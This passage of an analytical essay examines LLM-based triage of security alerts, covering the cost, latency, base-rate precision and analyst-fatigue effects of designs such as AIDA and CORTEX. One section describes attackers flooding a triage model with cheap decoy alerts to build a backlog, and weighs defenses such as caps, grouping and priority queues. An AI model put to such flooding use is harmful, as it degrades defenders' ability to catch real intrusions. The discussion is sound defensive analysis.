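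Two of the measures are ambiguous. The paper's list of metrics specifies output tokens, but its results section refers to the tokens that CORTEX "processes", which would normally include input. The timings fit an output-only count reasonably well, since the model without tools would have written 75 tokens per second and the tool-using agent 93, both plausible speeds for a hosted model. At GPT-4.1's prices, 23,600 output tokens would cost $0.19 before any charge for input. If the 23,600 tokens include input, in the 80:20 mix used for AIDA, the total cost is about $0.08.

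The false-positive rate has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues define it as computed on "non-actionable predictions", which taken literally would describe wrongly closed alerts. Elsewhere they treat it as a measure of false alarms, which is probably what they meant. If so, the improvement is notable, because a rule that escalates an alert whenever any workflow's result goes against closing it should tend to produce more false alarms.

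CORTEX's median time per alert was 28 seconds under its target of about three minutes, but some alerts in the slower half may well have missed the target.

The gap between AIDA's 12.7 seconds and CORTEX's 152.4 probably has several causes. Models read input quickly but write output one token at a time, so CORTEX would be much slower if its 23,600 tokens were all output. The time also depends on the tools. ALERT-BENCH ran its log store and search service on one dedicated server that held a few days of one small network's logs. Searches in a large company's log store can take much longer, so a SOC that adopted AIDA might wait longer than 12.7 seconds.

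*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) reports a much smaller demonstration that timed hypothesis generation separately. GPT-4 proposed three explanations for an unusual login request: a stolen password, abuse of login tickets and a harmless misconfiguration. Software then compared each one with a map of the network. Generating the hypotheses took 480 of the 506 milliseconds, and checking them took 8. This was one worked case on an invented network of 50 machines, and half a second is enough time for only a few dozen tokens at the speeds in the CORTEX test. The result supports the expectation that model calls account for most of the delay when the other steps are simple lookups, but it is weak evidence of how long a real challenge would take.

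### The bill for 10,000 alerts a day

At the published costs, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay about $160 a day to run a single pass on each alert, or $1,090 a day to run AIDA, a difference of about $340,000 a year. Many SOCs have several times as many alerts, and their costs would be proportionally higher.

Models newer than GPT-4.1 have very different prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives the late-2026 rates for GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top one. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model for simpler tasks. The table keeps the original experiment's token counts and 80:20 split and changes only the prices.

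| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Single pass, per day | AIDA, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | $160 | $1,090 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $9 | $61 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $183 | $1,222 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $731 | $4,888 |

The choice of model now affects the bill far more than the decision to challenge verdicts. Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna for the same tokens, while AIDA costs less than seven times as much as a single pass. Running AIDA on Luna would cost less than a single pass on GPT-4.1, but it might not work as well. Tsegai and colleagues did not test these models, and AIDA's F1 ranged from 0.098 to 0.952 across the five open-weight models they did test.

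Newer models may also use more tokens than GPT-4.1 on the same task, because many of them write out reasoning before they answer, a step GPT-4.1 doesn't have. Providers charge for this reasoning as output. If each of AIDA's roughly seven calls included 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the bill on GPT-6.2 Sol would rise by about $730 a day, or 60%.

Prompt caching can reduce the cost of repeated text. The provider stores the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charges a lower rate for that part when a later request begins with exactly the same text. On GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes, 25% more than the normal input price, and $0.10 per million to reuse it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, usually charges 10% of the input price for reuse, and 5% or 2.5% on some newer models.

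If half of AIDA's input came from the cache and the system stored the other half for later use, the daily bill on Sol would fall from $1,222 to about $1,030. With three quarters from the cache, it would be about $870. It could not fall below about $680 at the assumed split between input and output, because caching does not reduce the cost of output.

AIDA's design limits how much of each prompt it can reuse from the cache. Each role's instructions are the same for every alert, and with an alert arriving about every nine seconds, they would stay in the cache all day. The evidence is harder to reuse. If each role's prompt opens with its own instructions, the Adversary and the Judge cannot reuse evidence the Strategist has already processed, because their prompts begin differently. The Strategist's summaries save tokens, but they also change the text from one call to the next, which would reduce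 the savings from caching even if a designer put the evidence first.

OpenAI charges more for faster answers. It takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight, but these discounts are of little use for an alert that needs an answer within minutes. Its Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times after that. Running AIDA on Ultrafast Sol would cost about $3,700 a day at first and twice that from March 2027.

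### How many investigations run at once

A slower investigation need not reduce the number of alerts that a system handles, as long as the system can work on enough of them at the same time. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, gives the number it needs:

*L* = *λ* × *W*

*L* is the average number of investigations in progress, *λ* (lambda) is the rate at which alerts arrive, and *W* is the average time each investigation takes. The law holds for any steady stream, no matter how irregular the gaps between alerts are.

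Ten thousand alerts a day is 0.116 alerts per second. At that rate, about 1.5 investigations are open at any moment if each takes AIDA's 12.7 seconds, and about 18 if each takes CORTEX's 152 seconds (treating its median as an average). A hosted model can easily handle either number, so the extra time creates no backlog on an ordinary day.

But alerts often come in bursts. A scan or a faulty detection rule might set off 1,000 alerts in five minutes, or 3.3 per second. If each investigation took 12.7 seconds, about 42 would be open at once. If each took 152 seconds, the number would level off at about 500 after two and a half minutes. If those investigations used 23,600 tokens each, the system would need almost five million tokens per minute, and providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. It would also send about ten searches per second to a log store that human analysts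 are using at the same time.

If the system can run only 50 investigations at once, it can finish nearly four alerts per second when each investigation takes 12.7 seconds, which is fast enough to keep up with the burst. When each takes 152 seconds, it finishes one alert about every three seconds and needs 51 minutes to clear all 1,000. An alert that arrives halfway through the burst then gets its verdict about 23 minutes later, after spending nearly all of that time waiting in line. That delay is more than 100 times as long as with the faster investigations, although each investigation takes only 12 times as long.

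### Compared with the speed of an intruder

How much delay a SOC can accept depends on what an intruder can do in the meantime. The usual measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to one system and their move to another. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that introduced the measure, reported that breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 averaged 29 minutes and was as short as 27 seconds. It calculated that intruders moved 65% faster than in 2024.

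CORTEX's 152-second investigation takes 9% of the average intruder's breakout time, and AIDA's 12.7-second one takes less than 1%. Against the fastest intruder, CORTEX would finish two minutes too late, and AIDA would use almost half the time. The real margin is smaller in every case, because breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, but triage can't start until a detection rule raises an alert.

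These figures describe 2025, and attacks have become faster since. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike itself is moving away from breakout time because AI agents work so quickly, though its executives haven't agreed on a replacement. One candidate is the number of commands an attacker issues. According to CrowdStrike, a person at a keyboard issues dozens per hour and an AI agent about 1,500. At that rate, an agent issues about five commands during a 12.7-second investigation and about 63 during a 152-second one. Switching from CORTEX's single-agent baseline to CORTEX gives an attacking agent time to issue 45 more commands.

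Columbus also describes an AI agent that carried out a complete attack on an Amazon decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CORTEX's median investigation would take a fifth of that time. In the backlog example, the alert that waited 23 minutes would get its verdict well after such an attack had ended. Data theft usually takes longer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the fastest attackers it investigated needed 72 minutes from first access to taking data out. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell products meant to speed up defense and mainly see attacks on their own customers, so their averages may not hold for other organizations.

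A verdict alone also doesn't stop an attack. If the system escalates the alert to a person, the wait for that person will often be much longer than the model's investigation. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, published its times for an attack in September 2026 in which AI agents did most of the work. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. A staffed SOC should respond far sooner, but even a ten-minute wait for an analyst is several times longer than CORTEX's whole investigation. The extra seconds matter most where software can contain a threat without waiting for a person, and where alerts arrive in bursts and form a queue, so the delays add up.

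### Floods of decoy alerts

An attacker can also cause a burst on purpose. Many detection rules respond to events that outsiders can trigger, such as odd web requests. Sending thousands of these costs almost nothing, but the defender pays for each investigation. At the published GPT-4.1 costs, 100,000 decoy alerts would add $1,600 with a single pass and $10,900 with AIDA. Wei and colleagues mention denial of service against a model, the general kind of attack this belongs to, among the recognized risks of language-model applications.

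For many organizations, the delay would matter more than the money. Decoys take up investigation capacity, so an alert about the real intrusion has to wait behind them. The more calls and searches a triage step makes, the fewer decoys it takes to create a backlog. Ambiguous decoys are the most effective because they can lead a Judge to order further rounds. A large web scan during an intrusion, like the ones behind most of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts, can also create a backlog, even if the attacker didn't plan it.

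The simplest defense is a cap. AIDA's limits on searches and rounds keep any single alert to a little over three times the average number of model calls. A SOC can also cap how much it spends on alerts from one rule or one address in an hour, but it then has to decide what to do with alerts over the cap. Closing them would let an attacker hide an intrusion by exceeding the limit, while escalating them all would pass the flood on to the analysts. Giving them a cheaper single pass avoids both problems but lets the attacker turn off the extra scrutiny.

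Grouping alerts reduces the number of investigations. The seven mail logins in the ALERT-BENCH trace could share one investigation, and AgentSOC merges duplicate and related alerts before any model call. The mail-login rule alone raised about a third of the alerts in the main ALERT-BENCH sample, so the reduction could be large. But an attack alert could end up in a group of harmless ones and get their verdict. Grouping by content could not separate three attack alerts in that sample from benign alerts, because their log lines match.

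A priority queue puts alerts about important machines or from severe rules first, without changing the total number of investigations. In the example with 50 places and 152-second investigations, a place opens up about every three seconds, so the investigation of an alert at the front of the queue would start almost at once instead of after more than 20 minutes. This works only while few alerts qualify for the front, and an attacker who knows which rules count as severe can try to trigger them. A separate limit for each source makes that harder, because a flood from one address can take up only a few of the 50 places.

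## How many benign alerts does it send to analysts?

On ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated one of the 1,022 benign alerts. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 but caught 84 more attack alerts. This tradeoff would be much less favorable in most working SOCs. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, but in a real queue they are so rare that even a small error rate on benign alerts can produce more false escalations than correct ones.

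### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for intrusion detectors, the software that raises alerts in the first place. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The term *b* × *r* is the share of all cases that are attacks and raise an alarm, and (1 − *b*) × *f* is the share that are harmless but still raise one. When attacks are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*.

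Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if the detector raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, precision drops to 2%, even with perfect recall.

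The same formula applies to triage, with alerts in place of log records. Detection rules discard most harmless activity before triage, so the base rate should be higher than in Axelsson's example, but it can still be very low. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. They linked 1,114 of 14.4 million network alerts over 578 days, or about 0.01%, to successful attacks.

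Those few alerts were also clustered in time. One break-in through a misconfigured database set off 1,101 alerts within hours, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114. On most other days, the queue held no alerts from a known successful attack, so no triage system could have had a precision above zero.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

Suppose a queue holds 10,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks, and each system keeps the error rates it had on ALERT-BENCH. The 0.1% base rate of attacks lies between those of ALERT-BENCH and the Illinois center. The figures below are calculated from the counts that Tsegai and colleagues published, and nobody has measured them on a real queue.

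Direct-Prompt would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks (10 × 134/225) and wrongly escalate about 10 of the 9,990 benign alerts (9,990 × 1/1,022). AIDA would catch about 9.7 attacks and wrongly escalate about 117 benign alerts. Compared with Direct-Prompt, AIDA would catch about 3.7 more attacks and wrongly escalate about 107 more benign alerts, or about 29 for each extra attack caught.

The number of extra false escalations per extra attack caught is

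(1 − *b*)/*b* × (difference in false-positive rate)/(difference in recall)

The last fraction is the same for any base rate, about 0.029 for these two systems. The rest grows quickly as attacks become rarer.

| Base rate | Direct-Prompt's precision | AIDA's precision | Extra false escalations per extra attack alert caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (ALERT-BENCH) | 99% | 95% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 86% | 45% | 2.9 |
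| 0.1% | 38% | 8% | 29 |
| 0.01% | 6% | 0.8% | 288 |

Even at 0.1%, about one in 30 of the extra escalations is an attack, compared with one in 2,500 of the alerts that Direct-Prompt closes. The extra escalations are therefore worth reading if analysts have time to spare.

After automatic blocking, the Illinois center still had about 13,764 alerts a day for a SOC team of nine. At the ALERT-BENCH rates, Direct-Prompt would wrongly escalate about 13 of them a day and AIDA about 160. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes that an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, so AIDA's false escalations would take about 13 hours of work a day. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at roughly one hour per detection. At that pace, the same alerts would take about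 160 hours, more than the whole team works in a day.

### How far to trust the rates

Direct-Prompt made only one false-positive error, so its false-positive rate is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.55%, or 2 to 55 false escalations in the example. For AIDA, which made 12 such errors, the interval is 67 to 204 false escalations. If the two systems' errors are independent, the interval for the difference is roughly 40 to 195 extra false escalations, or 11 to 52 for each extra attack.

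These intervals account only for chance, and they hold only if the next queue resembles ALERT-BENCH. Three detection rules produced 981 of its 1,022 benign alerts: successful mail logins, a generic network warning and the start of encrypted connections. The error rate could be very different in a SOC whose rules flag other kinds of harmless activity. In the second ALERT-BENCH scenario, AIDA wrongly escalated two of 317 benign alerts. At that rate, the example would have 63 false escalations instead of 117.

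The sample is also too small to show that any system is good enough for a real queue. If 0.1% of alerts are real attacks, AIDA can wrongly escalate no more than about one in 1,030 benign alerts if half of its escalations are to be real attacks. If 0.01% are real attacks, the limit is about one in 10,300. But a system that wrongly escalated none of 1,022 benign alerts could have a true false-escalation rate as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound.

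Other test sets have similar limits. Jajodia and colleagues tested triage on one set of 100 alerts, half of them true positives, and another set of 35, with five true positives. Erbacher criticizes detector research for also using test data with too high a share of attacks, citing a data set in which 40% of the test cases were attacks.

Rates can also change within one organization. Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike trained a triage model on eight weeks of detections from Windows computers, validated it on the next two weeks and tested it on the week after. At the strictest confidence setting, 98.0% of its benign verdicts were correct in validation, but only 90.8% were correct in the test week. The incorrect verdicts are missed threats, not false escalations, but a change in the incoming alerts could affect the rate of either.

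### What counts as a false alarm

Yang and colleagues count an alert as a true attack only if the attacker got in or caused damage. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, nearly all of them network scans, and 49% had a legitimate explanation. The cause of the rest is unknown. The base rate is therefore 0.01% if the SOC wants to hear only about successful attacks, and more than 27% if it also wants to hear about failed attempts.

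This choice affects AIDA more than its 12 errors do. Web scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, and the benchmark counts each escalated scan as a success. The Illinois center had about 6,800 alerts a day from failed attempts and automatically blocked the addresses behind them. If those alerts went to AIDA instead, and its recall was the same as on web scans, it would send about 6,700 of them to analysts every day. An analyst who cares only about break-ins would consider nearly all of them false alarms.

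Erbacher found papers that used "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, or the share of attacks that a detector misses. In the CORTEX paper, Wei and colleagues use "false-positive rate" in two ways. They cite rates near 99% in SOCs, meaning the share of alarms that are false, and then report 14.2% for their own system. If that figure is the share of benign alerts that CORTEX escalates, the 10,000-alert queue would contain about 1,420 false escalations, compared with 2,490 for the single agent with tools.

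### The design decides the direction

Extra reasoning can lengthen or shorten the queue. The table applies each design's ALERT-BENCH rates to the same 10,000 alerts.

| Design | False escalations (of 9,990 benign alerts) | Attacks caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 10 | 6.0 |
| ReAct | 147 | 4.8 |
| Self-Consistency | 29 | 4.6 |
| Self-Refine, before its review | 78 | 5.2 |
| Self-Refine, after its review | 635 | 4.9 |
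| Chain-of-Verification, before its review | 156 | 5.4 |
| Chain-of-Verification, after its review | 674 | 3.0 |
| AIDA, before the challenge | 420 | 9.7 |
| AIDA, after the challenge | 117 | 9.7 |

On the benchmark, Self-Refine's review raised false escalations from 8 to 65, while AIDA's challenge cut them from 43 to 12. In the example queue, the challenge would spare analysts about 300 false alarms and raise precision from 2% to 8%.

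AIDA still escalates more benign alerts than Direct-Prompt because its Strategist follows a strict rule for closing alerts. A team that copied that rule but left out the challenge would catch just as many attacks in this example, but with more than three times as many false escalations.

The result also depends on the model. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models on 300 alerts, 246 of them benign. Their published precision and recall imply one false escalation with Qwen3.5 9B, five with GPT-OSS 120B, 30 with Llama 3.1 70B, 31 with Gemma4 31B and 43 with Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma4 caught every attack alert, but at its false-positive rate the 10,000-alert queue would produce about 1,260 false escalations.

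Canale's simulated company shows the same trade-off without any challenge step. Before triage, its detectors produced 32.7 false positives a day. A small Gemini model that read each alert once cut that to 2.7, but it closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found. When the model could investigate alerts as an agent with tools, analysts received alerts for 47% of all attacks, up from 30%, and 18.7 false positives a day, up from 2.7.

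Canale also tried a stricter rule, which let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false positives a day, or about one for each attack recovered. That ratio is very good, but 57% of the alerts in this simulated queue were real. The same rule would add far more false positives per recovered attack where attacks are rare.

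### "Uncertain" verdicts

AIDA's Judge has to close or escalate every alert by its last round. Other systems allow a third answer, which can make their error counts look much better. Eilertsen tested a workflow that allows one on two half-hour windows of logs from one web server. In one window, an attacker scans the server, guesses passwords and tries to get in. The other contains no known attack. Each investigation starts with an invented alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour".

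The model first gets a summary of the network alerts in the window. It chooses up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and must search the text logs for keywords. A second call to the same model summarizes the results, and a third gives the verdict. The model is instructed to answer "malicious" or "benign" only when its confidence is high. Otherwise it can answer "uncertain" or send the case back once for more evidence.

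Four models each ran 100 times on each window. The workflow has no challenge step, but a challenger that objected strongly to both verdicts would probably push a model toward the same middle answer.

| Model | Attack window: malicious / uncertain / benign | Harmless window: malicious / uncertain / benign | Second rounds, harmless window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 | 75 |
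| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 | 0 |
| **All 400 runs** | 370 / 23 / 7 | 2 / 172 / 226 | 208 |

The searches helped the models detect the attack. The models never called the attack window malicious when they received only the alert and the summary, but they did so in 370 of 400 runs with the full workflow.

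On the harmless window, only two of the 400 runs ended in "malicious", a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But another 172 ended in "uncertain", and Eilertsen accepts that such cases need manual investigation. Counting them as escalations raises the false-positive rate to 43.5%. GPT-5-mini, which detected the attack every time, never closed the harmless case. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* pointed out that this would send every false alarm to a human reviewer.

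GPT-5-mini did a second round of searches in 98 of its 100 runs on harmless traffic, and its verdict was still uncertain every time. One likely reason is that a benign verdict needs a different kind of evidence from a malicious one. The attack window contains 286 failed logins for a single user, which is enough to justify "malicious", but no single log line can show that half an hour of traffic was harmless.

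An uncertain verdict on a benign alert gives the analyst about as much work as a wrong "malicious" verdict. Either way, someone has to open the alert, find out what happened and rule out an attack. The model's notes might shorten that work, but Eilertsen did not measure how analysts used them. An uncertain verdict is less likely than a "malicious" one to trigger automatic containment of a harmless user or machine.

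Eilertsen defends the cautious verdicts by arguing that uncertainty is better than classifying an attack as benign. A model that resolves only some alerts still gives analysts more time for the rest. Claude 3 Haiku fits this description, since it closed 89 of its 100 harmless runs and never closed the attack, but GPT-5-mini saved no work on harmless cases.

The defense rests on comparing one uncertain verdict with one missed attack, but that comparison changes when attacks are rare. If the pooled results held in the queue of 10,000 alerts, about 4,300 benign alerts and 0.6 attacks would end as "uncertain". Analysts would have to read about 7,500 uncertain benign alerts to find one attack. One in 1,000 alerts in the unsorted queue is an attack, so analysts would find attacks faster by picking alerts at random from the whole queue than by reading the uncertain ones.

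GPT-5-mini is an extreme case of this. It answered "malicious" in every attack run and "uncertain" in every harmless one, so closing its uncertain cases would have produced no errors in 200 runs. Adopting that rule on this evidence would be reckless, because a quieter attack might also leave the model uncertain. The 400 harmless runs all repeat the same half hour of logs, so they show how consistent the models are but provide little evidence of how often other benign alerts would get the same answers.

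Wei and colleagues made the opposite choice with CORTEX, which labels alerts with too little evidence "Undetermined" and counts them as non-actionable, like false positives. This keeps doubtful alerts out of the analysts' queue, but any attack among them is missed. Two systems that are equally good at telling attacks from benign alerts could therefore have very different false-positive rates just because they classify doubtful alerts differently.

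Khanna and colleagues use a separately trained model to determine how much doubt is acceptable. It estimates the chance that the verdict is right, based on the detection, the reasoning and the verdict itself. At the strictest setting, the system could automatically close 64.8% of the benign detections in the test week, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give only a label. That would still leave more than a third of the benign detections for analysts, and more than 9% of the closures at this setting were wrong.

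## What do extra false alarms do to human analysts?

Alert fatigue is the usual name for the harm that too many alerts do to analysts. They may leave alerts unopened, take longer over each one, judge them less accurately, stop trusting the system that raised them, or burn out and quit. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts call malicious, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds a limit appropriate for that SOC. The third is closest to fatigue in the ordinary sense, but the evidence they cite for it consists of analysts' impressions and practitioner reports.

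### What "99% false positives" meant

The best-known figure on false alarms is one lead analyst's estimate, given in an interview, that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". It appears in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Their own counts varied widely, with one reporting a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated and another reporting 50 in every 200.

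Most of the 99% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches activity that turns out to be legitimate. Analysts distinguish these from false alarms, in which the detection tool is mistaken. One interviewee's SOC received a flood of accurate alerts about outdated versions of Java, because many companies still run them. The same SOC got false alarms from a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Each sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command.

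Analysts count the two separately because they need different fixes. A better rule could ignore furniture sales, but when a rule already works as intended, someone who knows the organization has to recognize which outdated software it has decided to keep. Analysts at another SOC saw a huge amount of unusual network traffic that the networking team, sitting next to them, couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. A challenge step might have suggested that explanation, but could have confirmed it only if someone had recorded the change where the model could search.

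### Alerts that nobody opens

Yang and colleagues did not report how many alerts the Illinois center's analysts opened, but they must have opened far fewer than the total. If each analyst reviewed 12 alerts an hour, as Erbacher assumes, the team of nine could review 864 in an eight-hour day, or 6% of the 13,764 left after automatic blocking. They would have to skip the rest or deal with them in bulk.

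Alerts about a real attack can go unrecognized for hours in such a queue, as happened during the center's database break-in. At 03:44 one night in November 2021, an alert showed that one of the center's servers was scanning 250 outside machines. About 1,100 more alerts followed. An analyst recognized the attack at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. Over two decades of incidents, attacks began more often outside working hours, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Part of the delay is therefore probably due to having fewer people on duty at night, rather than to their inattention.

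Security teams can also fail to act on an alert after someone has escalated it. Before the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been skeptical of the tool. The case is a warning for model-based triage because the alarm had already passed a first review.

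According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts also write blanket rules to suppress alerts, or skim by severity and trust the tool's score. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that suppressions meant to reduce false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. A suppression that an overloaded analyst adds can therefore hide attacks long after the queue has shrunk.

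### Slower reviews, with little clear change in accuracy

Layman and Roden (2023) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They kept results from 51 of the 52 people they recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists. Each participant judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A random half saw 25 true and 25 false alarms. The others saw 7 true and 43 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 86%.

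Roden and Layman (2020) modeled the alarms in *Cry Wolf* on real ones from the university. In one true alarm, the logins come from Seattle and Moscow, less than two hours apart, through ordinary internet providers. In one false alarm, they come from Miami and London 54 minutes apart, but the Miami login is from a phone that still connects through its home network while its owner travels. Participants had a playbook with travel times and advice about details like these. Nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

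| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Precision (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All judgments that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The mix of alarms explains nearly all of the fall in precision. The published averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%. If the second group had escalated true and false alarms at the first group's rates, it would have escalated about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones, for a precision of 31%, close to its actual 33%. This is Axelsson's base-rate argument applied to people instead of detectors.

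The difference in true alarms caught could be due to chance, and the medians were close, at 83% and 86%. But one group had only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in the share caught.

The 40% increase in time is statistically clear, but its cause is uncertain. People may check more carefully when most alarms are false. Or false alarms may take longer to judge than true ones, so a queue with more of them would take longer even if people worked the same way. This would explain the whole increase only if a false alarm took about 24 seconds to judge and a true one about 8. Layman and Roden did not compare the times for true and false alarms.

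The groups also reported similar effort, frustration and confidence. Everyone finished within an hour, so the experiment helps show the effects of a high share of false alarms but reveals little about fatigue, which would build up over shifts and months.

### Rare attacks and distrust

Even in the harder condition, one alarm in seven was real, a far higher share than in most SOC queues. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, though the decline was clear only when 99% of the emails were harmless. They also cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which one group practiced on a set of alarms that was 52% threats and another on a set that was 12% threats. When both groups then judged the same new alarms, the first group caught more threats and made fewer false-positive errors. Analysts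 who seldom see an attack may get too little practice at recognizing one.

Distrust, by contrast, can lead people to dismiss an alarm they could have judged correctly. In the experiments that Layman and Roden review, people acted on about the same share of a system's alarms as they had learned were correct, whether that was 25%, 50% or 75%. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with ten from attacks, about 38% of Direct-Prompt's escalations and 8% of AIDA's would be real. If analysts acted on escalations at those rates, they would act on about 2.3 attack alerts from Direct-Prompt and only 0.7 from AIDA, even though AIDA would have sent them more attack alerts.

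That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that reading an escalation doesn't help the analyst tell whether it is real. People who know a system is unreliable also check its alarms more often if they can. When they have too little information to check, they tend to go along with every alarm or ignore them all. The evidence attached to an escalation may therefore affect trust as much as the share of escalations that are right.

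### Burnout and turnover

In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015) used anthropological methods to study a corporate SOC for six months, then checked their explanation against field notes from a SOC in higher education. They concluded that burnout comes from human, technical and managerial problems that make each other worse, and leads to poor judgments and high turnover.

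According to Microsoft's summary of this model, its four factors are skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Analysts whose tasks never vary have little chance to be creative, and so they grow less. False alarms are not one of the factors, but they can do harm in this way when they make the work repetitive. By this reasoning, 100 alerts about near-identical mail logins would probably wear an analyst down more than 100 varied, puzzling alerts, even if all of them were harmless.

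Thimmaraju (2026), in *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts*, also looks to the design of SOC work for ways to prevent burnout. If job design matters this much, fewer false escalations would remove only part of the problem.

The figures on turnover are weak. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025) reports that nearly 46% of cybersecurity leaders were considering leaving their roles, but this figure covers leaders rather than analysts, and many who consider leaving will stay. Security Magazine reported on a 2022 industry survey about cloud security alerts in which 62% of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to turnover. That figure also reflects opinion, so it can't be used to calculate how many extra false escalations it takes to lose an analyst.

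### One more false alarm in a crowded queue

The simplest way to account for a false escalation is to count a fixed amount of analyst time for it, such as five minutes. This works while the analyst has time to spare, but in a crowded queue those five minutes also delay every alert behind the false escalation.

Suppose an analyst can review 12 escalations an hour and takes them in the order they arrive. For a queue with random arrivals and review times, a standard formula gives the average time from an escalation's arrival to the end of its review:

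*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

Here *μ* (mu) is the number of alerts the analyst can review per hour, and *λ* (lambda) is the number that arrive per hour. With six arrivals an hour, the average delay is 10 minutes, and a seventh raises it to 12. With ten arrivals, the average is 30 minutes, and an eleventh raises it to an hour. The eleventh alert takes no longer to review than the seventh, but it adds 15 times as much to the average delay.

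When more escalations arrive than analysts can review, some go unopened. In the example of 10,000 alerts, Direct-Prompt would send about 16 escalations a day and AIDA about 127. The table shows how unopened escalations affect the comparison between the two, assuming that analysts open escalations in random order and recognize every attack alert they open.

| Escalations analysts can review in a day | Attack alerts opened with Direct-Prompt | Attack alerts opened with AIDA |
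|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 96 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 127 or more | 6.0 | 9.7 |

A SOC would find the same number of attacks with either system if its analysts reviewed about 78 alerts a day. With fewer reviews, it would find fewer attacks with AIDA, the more accurate system, because AIDA's extra false escalations would displace more attack alerts than it adds. One analyst who reviews 12 alerts an hour could review 96 in an eight-hour day. At the pace Khanna and colleagues give, an hour per investigation, it would take ten analysts to reach 78.

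Alert fatigue could also move the break-even point by slowing analysts down. The participants who saw more false alarms took 37% longer per alarm on average. If AIDA's queue slowed an analyst that much, 96 reviews a day would fall to 70, and the analyst would open 5.3 attack alerts, fewer than with Direct-Prompt. The exact figure is unreliable because it applies a result from short sessions with students to professional work, but the calculation shows that a modest slowdown can cancel a large gain in recall.

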